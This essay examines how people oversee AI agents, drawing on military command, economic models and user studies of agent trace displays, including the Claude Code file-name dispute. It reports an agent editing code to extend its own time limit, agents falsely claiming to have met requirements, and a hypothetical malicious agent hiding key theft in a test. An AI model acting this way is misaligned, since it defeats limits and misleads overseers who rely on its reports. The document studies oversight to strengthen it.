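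An overseer who saw only the goal, the expected plan and the result would have found nothing wrong. But the method gave the right answer by luck, and would have given a wrong one if the fly had been faster or slower. Similarly, the storage agent might delete the wrong folder and still cut the bill by 30 per cent, which would look like a success until somebody needed the missing files.

Limits can fail because of the same gap. Passi and Singh recount that The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024, ran some experiments past a time limit. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. An overseer who relies on limits therefore needs ones that the agent cannot change.

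More detailed instructions can narrow the gap but make delegating less useful. The laboratory compared sparse instructions with instructions that included intermediate steps and helper code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. The scientists also worried that writing a detailed enough prompt would amount to solving the problem themselves.

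Because these cases come from one laboratory and were chosen as instructive examples, they show that such errors happen but not how often. Samir Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study and Mitchell and colleagues' paper, so the three works are not fully independent support for the same view.

### What to sample from below

Overseers who work through goals and plans don't have to read everything, but they need some direct evidence of how the agent works. They can get it by picking a few finished jobs at random and following each from goal to result. They should pick the jobs themselves, because an agent's own account of its work can be misleading. In the laboratory, this kind of review revealed the single fly.

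Suppose a fraction *f* of jobs contain a certain fault, and the overseer recognises it with probability *d* when reviewing an affected job. The chance of finding at least one case in *k* randomly chosen jobs is

1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 5% of jobs have a particular fault and the overseer recognises it 80% of the time, reviewing a sample of 20 jobs gives a 56% chance of finding it, and 50 jobs an 87% chance. If only one job in a thousand has the fault, the chance with 50 jobs is about 4%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover an agent's common faults but a poor way to prevent rare disasters, so actions that could cause irreversible harm still need a check every time.

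When overseers don't read all of an agent's work, it helps to choose beforehand a few facts that would look different if the work had gone wrong. A researcher in Passi and Singh's laboratory did this when an agent was classifying the leg movements of walking flies. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked that one line rose as the other fell. If it didn't, something had gone wrong before the agent classified anything.

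Each check catches only some errors. Scientists program in both Python, which starts counting from zero, and MATLAB, which starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the leg plot would still look right. The researcher could catch that error by comparing a few labels with the video. For the storage job, the equivalent is to open some archived files and see whether they work.

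Overseers should also review where the agent departed from its plan, particularly where it dropped a check, switched methods or tried to change a limit. A departure may be sensible, but the overseer approved the plan without knowing about it.

None of this gives the overseer practice at making the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so an overseer could sketch a short plan before opening the agent's. Doing an occasional job by hand would give more practice, although how much an overseer needs is unknown. An engineer who archived one folder a month by hand, and asked its users before moving it, might learn about the payroll program before the agent archived the program's files.

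## How supervisors are drawn into detail

An engineer who checks the storage agent's work will eventually find a mistake, and may then start telling the agent exactly which commands to run. This is sometimes right, but it takes more knowledge than finding the mistake, and it takes time the engineer could spend on the plan and the limits.

### Inspecting, diagnosing and commanding

A supervisor can use detail to inspect what the agent did or is about to do, to diagnose what went wrong and why, or to command its individual actions.

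Suppose the engineer reads the log and sees that the agent is about to delete `projects`. After comparing a few more entries with the archive's list, the engineer finds that the agent looks for copies by the first word of a folder's name, so it takes the copy of `projects-old` for a copy of `projects`. Dictating the correct command would save this folder, but the agent might make the same mistake next week with `invoices` and `invoices-old`. A rule that the agent may delete a folder only if its full name is on the archive's list would prevent both mistakes. The engineer needs the detail to write that rule, but doesn't need to direct the agent's individual actions.

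Hiding the trace is therefore a poor remedy for meddling, because overseers need it for inspection and diagnosis.

### Generals with live video

The best-known accounts of supervisors being drawn into detail come from the American military. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching live video from an unmanned aircraft. The general saw armed men enter and leave a compound, concluded that it was a legitimate target and ordered a strike. He then chose the size of the bomb, a decision that junior officers would normally make.

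Singer sees the case for this. The general knows his own intent better than anyone, can react when the situation changes, and would have to answer for civilian deaths. But many of Singer's other examples are harder to defend. A captain hunting an insurgent got orders from a general four levels above him on where to place individual soldiers. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received incompatible orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to only patrol within five miles of the base.

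Senior commanders also misread what they saw. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, they watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan put Americans there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near some of his own on a digital map and reportedly berated a subordinate because Franks thought those units were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion. The map gave Franks plenty of detail about his own side, but the enemy groups were too small to appear on it.

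Even a well-informed intervention has drawbacks. When a general does a captain's job, the general's own work goes undone, because captains can't take over strategy. Decisions wait for the senior person, and one officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives sat in an e-mail queue for six hours. Junior officers who rarely decide anything also gain less of the experience they will need as generals.

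Singer's examples come largely from interviews, many of them anonymous, and some from officers who resented the interference. They show that commanders interfered, but not how often or whether the video caused it. Commanders who like to intervene may also be the ones who ask for the video. Defense One (2017) claims that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised control. Nextgov (2017), which carries the same commentary, cites a Harvard Business School study in which chief executives became more involved in daily business between 1986 and 2006, roughly when personal computers reached offices, but many other things changed in those twenty years. Singer also gives a counterexample in George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, who could have instructed distant units by radio and teletype but chose to set broad goals.

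Detailed information makes low-level command possible and tempting, but not inevitable. No experiment seems to have tested whether a fuller trace leads people to dictate an AI agent's actions. The temptation may well be stronger for an overseer than for a general, because the overseer only has to type a sentence and no junior officer will object.

### Mission command

Armies have long had an alternative to detailed orders, which they now call mission command. The superior states the purpose of an operation and its limits, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. Singer traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussian generals, who distinguished leading by task from leading by orders. Before the 1864 invasion of Schleswig, the commanding general supposedly told his officers only that he wanted to sleep in the enemy's capital within the week.

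The statement of purpose is called the commander's intent, and it matters most when the plan fails. A subordinate ordered to take a bridge that turns out to be gone can look for another crossing if he knows that the purpose is to get supplies across the river. Stewart (2022) asks whether written orders should lead subordinates to a single solution or set boundaries within which they can look for the best one. Mission command depends on setting boundaries, because subordinates have no room to adapt if the intent statement spells out each unit's movements.

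A superior who delegates the means still needs some information back. Commanders therefore specify in advance which facts they need for their own decisions, and subordinates report those at once and leave most other things for routine summaries. For the storage job, a mission order might look like this:

- **Purpose:** cut the monthly bill by 30 per cent without losing anything that people still use.
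- **Limits:** delete nothing without a checked copy, and leave the version history alone.
- **Report at once:** any sign that a person or program still uses a folder on the list; a forecast saving below 20 per cent; a need for wider access.
- **Report weekly:** folders moved, money saved and departures from the plan.

This filter catches only what somebody thought to ask for, so the engineer should still be able to open the trace.

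Mission command can also leave units poorly coordinated. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a target and an axis of advance and told them not to signal for more men or arms. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. AI agents could fail in a similar way if one archives files to a disk that another has orders to clear. Each agent would be acting within its limits, and only someone who sees both could prevent the loss.

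### How often subordinates match their commander's intent

Mission command works only if subordinates understand their commander's intent. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) studied how commanders communicate intent to remote subordinates who have to adapt a plan that no longer fits the situation. The participants were a battalion commander and four company commanders from each of four active US Army battalions.

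Each battalion commander wrote orders, including a statement of intent, for a defensive operation. The company commanders wrote their own orders from these and briefed them back. The researchers then gave every company commander two unexpected situations on paper. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's aims. In the other, the company completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the battalion commander's statement contained enough information to guide the response.

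This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53%, matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and matched the intent by accident. In another three, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he expected, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six, 11 of the 32 decisions matched, or 34%.

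Company commanders who matched the intent generally worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the written statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who didn't match it mostly ignored the statement. Some stuck to their original mission even though events nearby had made it pointless, and some waited for more information. In a few cases the two commanders disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. They had worked together for between a week and 21 months, and knowing each other longer didn't seem to help.

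The study shows that a written intent and a briefing back can leave large misunderstandings, even among officers with similar training. But the 34% is not a failure rate for mission command, because four battalions are a small sample, the company commanders couldn't ask questions, and a decision that differs from the superior's may still be good. The study also didn't compare intent with detailed orders, which would have been little use in situations nobody had planned for.

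The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US military's senior leadership, describe trust, close relationships and shared context as the basis of speed and agility. But a company's engineers and its AI agent share little unwritten background, such as which departments complain when files move. The agent's statement of what it intends may also be less reliable than an officer's. An officer who briefs a commander on a plan normally means to carry it out and will answer for it later, whereas a language model can restate a goal accurately and then take actions that don't serve it.

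But the study's method suits agents well. Before the storage job, the engineer could write down how the agent should respond to a few surprises, such as a folder that only the payroll program reads, and then check whether it responds that way. Asking the agent what it would do is quick, but running it on a copy of the storage system gives better evidence, because its answers may not predict its actions. An engineer could put an agent through fifty such cases overnight, whereas an army can't easily rehearse every order with every officer.

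### Holmström: information and incentives

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the best-known economic argument for employers knowing more about their workers. It shows that any additional information about a worker's actions, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

One of Holmström's examples is a machine repairer whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the employer sees only the running time, pay has to depend on it to encourage effort. The repairer then bears the risk of bad luck, and a repairer who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. An extra signal, such as an unreliable record of hours spent on the repair, helps the employer tell laziness from bad luck and reward effort while exposing the repairer to less risk.

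The result assumes that the worker dislikes effort and risk, and that both sides can enforce a pay rule agreed beforehand. Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show that when a worker has several tasks, paying more for one draws attention away from the others.

Very little of this applies directly to an AI agent, which receives no wage and has no income to insure. The theorem also concerns information that feeds into a fixed rule, so it doesn't support letting a supervisor watch the work and step in at will. The nearest equivalent is training, where developers reward some behaviour and more information could make the reward more accurate. Even there, the warning about several tasks seems at least as relevant as the theorem. If developers reward an agent for tidy reports, it may get better at writing them without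 getting better at checking copies.

### Aghion and Tirole: overruling and initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions. A superior who has the right to decide but knows little will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. A superior who learns more will overrule more often. The subordinate then has less reason to investigate, because the work affects the decision only when the superior hasn't already found an answer.

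Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns which project is best and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. Count the superior's favourite project as worth 1, and the subordinate's favourite as worth *a* to the superior. Before the cost of the superior's own research, the superior can expect

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*.

If the subordinate's effort, *e*, stayed the same, knowing more would always help the superior. But suppose, for illustration, that *e* falls by as much as the superior's knowledge, *E*, rises, so that *e* = 1 − *E*, and that *a* is 0.8.

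| Superior's chance of being informed | Subordinate's chance of being informed | Expected value to the superior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

With these numbers, a half-informed superior does worse than one who stays out, and close involvement is worthwhile only if the superior has more than a 75% chance of finding the right answer. Aghion and Tirole likewise conclude that superiors should keep authority over matters they know very well.

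The model assumes that both sides start out ignorant, that finding a good project takes effort, and that the two sides want somewhat different things. It doesn't apply when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes people behave better in that case. So the engineer can check strictly that the agent deletes nothing without a copy, and still leave it to the agent to find savings.

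The prospect of being overruled probably doesn't discourage a language model, but an agent could still show less initiative for other reasons. It might take several corrections in one session as an instruction to ask about everything, or developers might train it on records of overseers who dictated each step. Both explanations are guesses. It is more certain that the case against meddling is stronger in practice than in the model, where a superior who overrules always knows the best project. A real superior may be as badly informed as Franks was by his map.

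Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between approval and full delegation. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can stop the work but loses something by doing so. The superior therefore stops it only when letting it continue would cause a large loss. This resembles letting an AI agent run and interrupting it when something serious comes up.

### Prat: visible actions and conformity

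In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) asks whether a superior can be better off not seeing what an expert does. The answer depends on whether the superior sees the expert's actions or only their consequences. Prat's abstract numerical example can be illustrated with a story about repairs.

Technicians decide whether to repair a machine or leave it running. Half the machines are faulty and half the technicians are skilled, but nobody, including the technicians, knows who is skilled. Each technician forms a private impression of the machine. Skilled technicians always recognise a faulty machine, but their impression of a sound one is right only half the time. Unskilled technicians are always guessing. The manager wants correct decisions, while the technicians want to look skilled.

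Technicians who follow their impressions make the right decision on three-quarters of the faulty machines and half of the sound ones, or 5/8 overall. Suppose the manager learns only whether each decision was right. A right decision raises the probability that the technician is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat prints 2/5 for the wrong decision, but the example's probabilities give 1/3, and the argument is the same.) Being right makes technicians look skilled, so they follow their impressions.

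Now suppose the manager also sees whether the technician repaired the machine. If technicians still followed their impressions, the manager would judge the probability of skill as follows:

| What the technician did | Machine was faulty | Machine was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired it | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Left it running | 0 | 1/2 |

Repairing never looks worse than leaving the machine alone, and it looks much better if the machine turns out to be faulty, so even a technician who thinks the machine is sound will repair it. Because every technician then makes the same choice, the share of right decisions falls from 5/8 to 1/2, and the manager learns nothing about who is skilled.

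This happens because one choice is such a strong sign of skill. If skilled technicians also recognised at least three-quarters of the sound machines, they would again benefit from following their impressions, and the manager would benefit from seeing their actions. Letting the manager see consequences also discourages conformity, because a technician who repairs a sound machine risks an obvious failure. Prat concludes that organisations shouldn't reveal actions before their consequences are visible.

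There is little evidence outside the model. Prat cites research in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitored them more closely and discussed strategy with the fund managers. The researchers offered the closer monitoring as one of several possible explanations. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that seeing consequences can also be harmful when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose a folder is 90% likely to be unused. An agent that tries to be right as often as possible will delete it. But if losing a folder in use costs £50,000 and keeping an unused one costs £100, deleting the folder costs £5,000 on average and keeping it costs £90.

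A deployed model may have no career to protect, but its developers can produce a similar effect by training it on reviewers' approval. If reviewers approve plans that look like what a good storage agent would do, training will make such plans more common, even when the agent has evidence for a different plan. For example, reviewers might expect the agent to archive old folders when most of a company's waste is in forgotten database backups. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* raises a related worry about human experts, whose observers may be unable to recognise good reasoning. Training on approval affects what overseers get to see, and this larger problem arises whenever an agent knows more than its reviewers.

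Prat's model applies less to live oversight, because its manager can only judge the technician afterwards, while an overseer who sees that an agent is about to delete something can prevent it. Approval prompts show actions before their consequences, which is good for stopping harm but, by Prat's reasoning, bad for deciding what to reward. Developers could keep the prompts and still base rewards mainly on results checked later. No one seems to have tested Prat's mechanism directly on AI agents.

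### When close direction is right

Some military writers think the fear of micromanagement has done damage. An article from the National Defense University argues that American commanders were reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan because of how they understood mission command. It cites the Army's study of Iraq, which found that good tactics failed to spread as a result. The think tank CEPA still favours leading by intent, partly because constant radio traffic reveals where commanders are, a danger that doesn't exist in an office.

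The case for close direction is strongest when an agent is new to the work. The engineer has no record of how the agent handles surprises and may have to direct the first few folders step by step. The case is also strong when the overseer has decisive knowledge that the agent lacks. The person who wrote the payroll program knows which folder it reads and has no reason to wait for the agent to find out.

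High stakes justify inspecting an agent's work closely and often stopping it, but they justify commanding a specific action only if the overseer knows what the agent should do next. A general, for example, can be right to halt a strike on a compound but the wrong person to choose the bomb. If the agent has misunderstood the intent, repeating the goal in the same words may not help, and the overseer may have to dictate an action to prevent immediate harm. The overseer should then find out what caused the misunderstanding and correct the goal, plan or limits, or the agent will need the same command again.

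Close direction should also be temporary. The engineer could direct the agent's work on the first five folders, watch the next twenty and intervene only if something is wrong, and then return to the weekly report. If the engineer is still correcting individual commands after that, either the agent isn't ready for the job or the instructions leave out something the engineer knows.

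## Displays that combine an overview with detail

An engineer who reads weekly reports still needs a quick way to see the detail when something looks wrong. Many agent products show a short overview that the overseer can expand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested displays of this kind in three studies of twelve people each, using Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. One design seemed to make reviewing faster, but people didn't catch more errors with it.

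### What people missed in an ordinary trace

Many actions in Magentic-UI's trace have an icon that opens the matching screenshot. A live view shows the browser while the agent works, and a summary with the answer appears at the end. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they couldn't watch any closely from start to finish.

One task was to order a pizza, and 1 of the 9 completed attempts was wrong (the one in which the log and the shopping cart disagreed). Another was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and 5 of 10 attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section. The last was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong.

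In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

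These figures reflect the agent's mistakes as well as the participants', so they don't show how much a better display would help. Some participants also noticed a problem and did nothing about it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. But nine of the twelve complained that the record was too long or repetitive, or that meaningful steps were hard to pick out.

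### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Like the abstraction hierarchy, the specification starts from what the result has to achieve.

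Participants judged three answers with each display, two of them wrong and one right. They could always open the full trace as well.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification may just have had the easiest errors. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers decided during the study, before the analysis, to count that answer as correct for some tasks. Eight of the twelve participants had already taken part in the first study, and the times include thinking aloud. The ranking is therefore only suggestive,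 and the reasons people gave for their mistakes are more useful.

### Why a sensible process can hide a faulty step

Six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Asking whether the process is reasonable is a fair test of the agent's method, but many of the agent's errors occur in carrying the method out. For the aquarium, a sensible process is to look up the prices of passes and daily tickets, multiply the daily price by four visits, and subtract. A flowchart of those steps would look the same whether the agent had read the child's price on the website or made it up.

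How much a reasonable process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong answers come from reasonable processes too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with a right answer and 80% of the runs with a wrong one. After seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should put the probability that the answer is right at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%,

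which is hardly more than before. The process would be much better evidence if wrong answers usually came from strange-looking plans, but language models are good at writing plausible plans even when they go on to make mistakes.

Four participants were reassured by the mere presence of supporting evidence. When several screenshots supported one point, people often didn't open them all. One participant complained that citations forced them to follow the agent's path, when other sources on the web might disagree.

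Leaving out the agent's process isn't a good solution either, because participants also found errors by following it. One saw that the agent had to find a review by a parent but had never checked whether the reviewer had a child. With the specification, several people struggled to connect the separate requirements to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary.

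### Linking requirements to the trace

In the third study, the researchers put the specification and the full trace on one screen and linked them. Clicking a requirement showed the text and screenshot that supported it. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that nobody could confirm it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this combined display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

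| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined display | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied. The interval for time runs from about a minute and a half faster to a few seconds slower, so the time saved may be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on about 22 judgements, some of which must have come from the same people.

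The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the combined display didn't help this group catch more errors. The small rise in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

The combined display may also have removed a useful warning sign, the doubt that can lead an overseer to look again or ask a colleague. With the ordinary trace, average confidence was 3.6 among participants who accepted a wrong answer and about 5 among those who accepted a right one. With the combined display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so participants were about as sure of wrong answers as of right ones.

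The green ticks may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a tick. Software that generated the annotations could add further mistakes.

Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage of the combined display. In all three studies, participants worked for a large technology company and had experience with agents. People who know less about agents might do worse with any of these displays, or benefit more from a good one.

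### Graphs that follow the data

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graph helped people find more errors. Its system, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph with a box for each operation and lines that show how data passes between them. Users can open a box to see its input and output, and can rerun that step.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs in which the agent had made a mistake or the prompt had contained one. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the graph, compared with 57% without it. The benefit depended on the kind of error.

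| Error | Found without the graph | Found with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out an instruction to save non-fiction books on a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

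The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In the books example, one participant saw two branches where there should have been three. The failure to use the reviews appeared as a missing line between two boxes, and most people overlooked it. No diagram of the process could show whether the place listed in the CV existed.

The flowchart in the earlier study may have done badly because it showed only the order of actions. Trace2Flow also shows which steps use which data, so it can reveal that a step has ignored some data. For the storage agent, a graph like this might show that the list of checked copies never reaches the deletion step. The graph would help less if the list did reach that step but the agent misread a folder name.

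The graph was also compared with a weaker baseline. Without it, participants saw the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final output, whereas participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study always had the full trace. Adding information about the process probably helps people who have little of it more than rearranging a detailed record helps people who already have one.

Every run that Wu and colleagues used contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work. The tasks were also short, based on automated workflows with paths of five to ten steps. A graph of a run with hundreds of tool calls would need its own summaries.

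Reviewers did best when they compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in 1 of the 10 where they looked at the output alone. One person decided that the agent had screened three CVs correctly because the spreadsheet had three rows. Reviewers were also wrong in both sessions where they relied on the graph alone. The comparisons may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may both compare more and notice more.

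Other displays summarise a run in layers. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one for developers of multi-agent systems. A developer first sees the overall plan and how far the system got with it, and can then open individual actions and the operations within them. Sheng and colleagues report that the display significantly improved how effectively and quickly developers identified and understood failures. An overseer may gain less, because someone diagnosing a failure usually knows there is a problem to find, while an overseer has to suspect one first.

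### Choosing what the overview shows

Overseers often open the detail only when the overview gives them a reason. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies described starting with the summary and clicking into it if anything seemed inaccurate. Overseers will probably miss an error if the summary gives no sign of it, even when the detail is easy to open.

The summary of a collapsed step should include any detail that would be different if the step had gone wrong. "Deleted 14 folders" reads the same whether or not `projects` was one of them. "Deleted 14 folders, 1 without a checked copy" is only a few words longer and gives the engineer a reason to open the list. Similarly, one participant suggested highlighting the requirements that the agent hadn't verified, so that people would see them on a first scan.

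Links make it much easier to get from a claim to the evidence. Everyone in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study consulted the text of the trace at some point, compared with half the participants in the second. But people tended to check what was easy to verify, such as sums, and missed errors elsewhere. The agent had also chosen the evidence, and several participants particularly liked links to the live website, where they could look for themselves. For the storage job, a link to the archive's own list of files would be better than a link to the agent's statement that it made a copy.

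Participants also liked having the agent's assumptions listed, and some used them to find errors. An agent makes many small decisions that nobody could foresee when approving the plan, such as which ticket price to use on a day when several apply. Asking the user about each one would be tiresome, but a list lets the user review them together afterwards. Some participants wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work.

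Such a list can still omit the most important assumption. The researchers wrote their lists by hand, but a product would need software to detect the agent's assumptions. The storage agent might list "a folder is unused if nobody has opened it for a year" without mentioning that the access log doesn't record access by programs. Two participants suspected that something was missing when the list was short or empty. They were right to be wary, because an empty list can mean either that the agent assumed nothing or that the software failed to detect its assumptions.

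Agents often change their plans when they run into obstacles. Three people in the first study wanted the changes shown clearly so that they wouldn't have to reread the whole plan. This matters most when someone has already approved the plan. If the storage agent drops its check on the copies because the checking tool has failed, the display should put the missing step next to the original one. Four participants wanted to go back to the step that had gone wrong, correct it and let the agent continue from there, which would take much less work than starting again.

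A display should also include what the agent looked for and didn't find. One participant ranked the specification first for this reason, and said the other two summaries conveyed confidence where there wasn't any. In the aquarium task, users who saw the note "child's price not found; estimated" would have known to look up the price. The combined display's yellow question mark serves the same purpose by distinguishing requirements the agent couldn't confirm from those it found evidence against.

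It is much harder to show whether the agent searched widely enough. Every participant in the third study complained about this on at least one task. One said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the search was complete. A list of the sources the agent opened would help somewhat, but overseers would still need to know which other sources exist.

### The dispute over Claude Code's file names

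Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) says that people can't assess whether an agent is on track if they get too little information, but irrelevant details can overwhelm them if they get too much. In its example, an agent asks for noise measurements in an office and proposes moving some desks. The request makes more sense once the agent explains that customers leave 40% more often when their sales representatives sit in the noisy area, which gives the overseer a figure to check. The framework also mentions Claude Code's to-do list, which shows what the agent plans to do and lets users ask about it or change it.

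Anthropic found that its users disagreed about the right level of detail. In February 2026 it changed Claude Code to show less about which files the agent was reading, searching or modifying, as Sawers (2026) reported in *Claude Code hid file-access data* for the software company Tessl. Instead of file names, users now saw a line such as "Read 3 files" and a keyboard shortcut to see the rest.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that when the product came out, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and users had complained that the output was overwhelming. Terminals have little space and a single font size, and some are slow to display a lot of text. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for more than a month, and Cherny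 said most users preferred it.

Many developers strongly disagreed. Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a summary of press coverage, lists four reasons for wanting the names: to check security, confirm the agent is using the right material, audit the conversation later, and interrupt the agent before it wastes tokens.

In reply to Cherny, a chief technology officer wrote that files with "payment" in their names could belong to quite different parts of a business. He wanted to see in the first three seconds which ones the agent had opened, and would then happily turn to something else. Another developer asked what use the number of files was to anyone. Cherny answered that the company didn't want to hide everything because it wanted users to still have some understanding of what the model was doing.

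The developers have the better argument about the count. It would be the same if the agent opened the wrong files, so it shows that the agent is busy but not whether it is on track. A line such as "Read 3 files in `payments`" would have taken little more space and answered the technology officer's question. Careful users also looked for file names when Claude Code was new. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, recalled in a July 2026 interview with Willison reading every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refusing in order to ask whether the agent had checked a particular file.

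Security is a weaker reason for showing file names to everyone. One developer discovered that Claude Code was reading a private login key only because the file's name appeared on screen. Another replied that nobody is secure if their safety depends on spotting one message in a stream of output, and that a malicious agent could hide the theft inside an ordinary-looking test. File names can alert someone to a problem, but the key also needs protection that doesn't depend on anyone watching the screen.

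Putting detail one keystroke away is less convenient for some people than for others. One user relies on a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, and has to listen to each line in turn rather than skip past details as sighted people can. For this user, the new default gave too little information and the detailed view gave far too much, while a short list of file names had been about right.

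Anthropic responded by changing the existing verbose mode, which had shown nearly everything. It now showed file names and search patterns, but users had to press the keyboard shortcut to see the agent's reasoning or the full output of its sub-agents. The default view kept the counts. The change gave some users the file names they had asked for, but annoyed others who had relied on the old verbose mode. Cherny admitted that the company should probably have renamed the mode. Several developers asked for separate settings for file names, commands, reasoning and sub-agents, which would fit the evidence that people need different details for different jobs.

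Neither side had measured how many errors people caught. Cherny's claim was about what users preferred, and people who reply to a post about an unpopular change aren't a representative sample. The Magentic-UI studies suggest that even reliable data on preferences wouldn't show how well a display works, since a display can make people more confident without helping them find mistakes.

Anthropic also stopped showing the model's reasoning by default. In a separate discussion, bcherny explained that most people don't look at the reasoning, and that leaving out summaries of it makes responses faster. Users can turn the summaries back on with a setting. In May 2026, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some developers at workshops in London felt pushed out of the programming process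 and had noticed that the reasoning was gone. Some developers who replied on Hacker News had used the reasoning to tell when the agent made a wrong assumption and interrupt it, although stated reasoning isn't always reliable.

### Should rules protect the detailed view?

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, had already argued that regulators should protect some displays. They worried that developers might remove useful features for convenience, because of market pressure, or after experiments on which version users like. From 22 agent systems, they identified six patterns that regulators could require:

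- a visible sequence of the agent's thoughts, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise directly while the agent handles sensitive material and records less of it
- rules that users can write for the agent, including when it must ask for approval
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, and of whether it is still secure

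Feng and colleagues recommend starting with the features that developers have the least commercial reason to provide. Many products already show the agent's thoughts because users find them helpful, but few show whether anything has leaked out of the sandbox. The Claude Code dispute suggests that developers' commercial reasons for providing a feature can change as agents improve, so even a feature that every product offers today may need protection.

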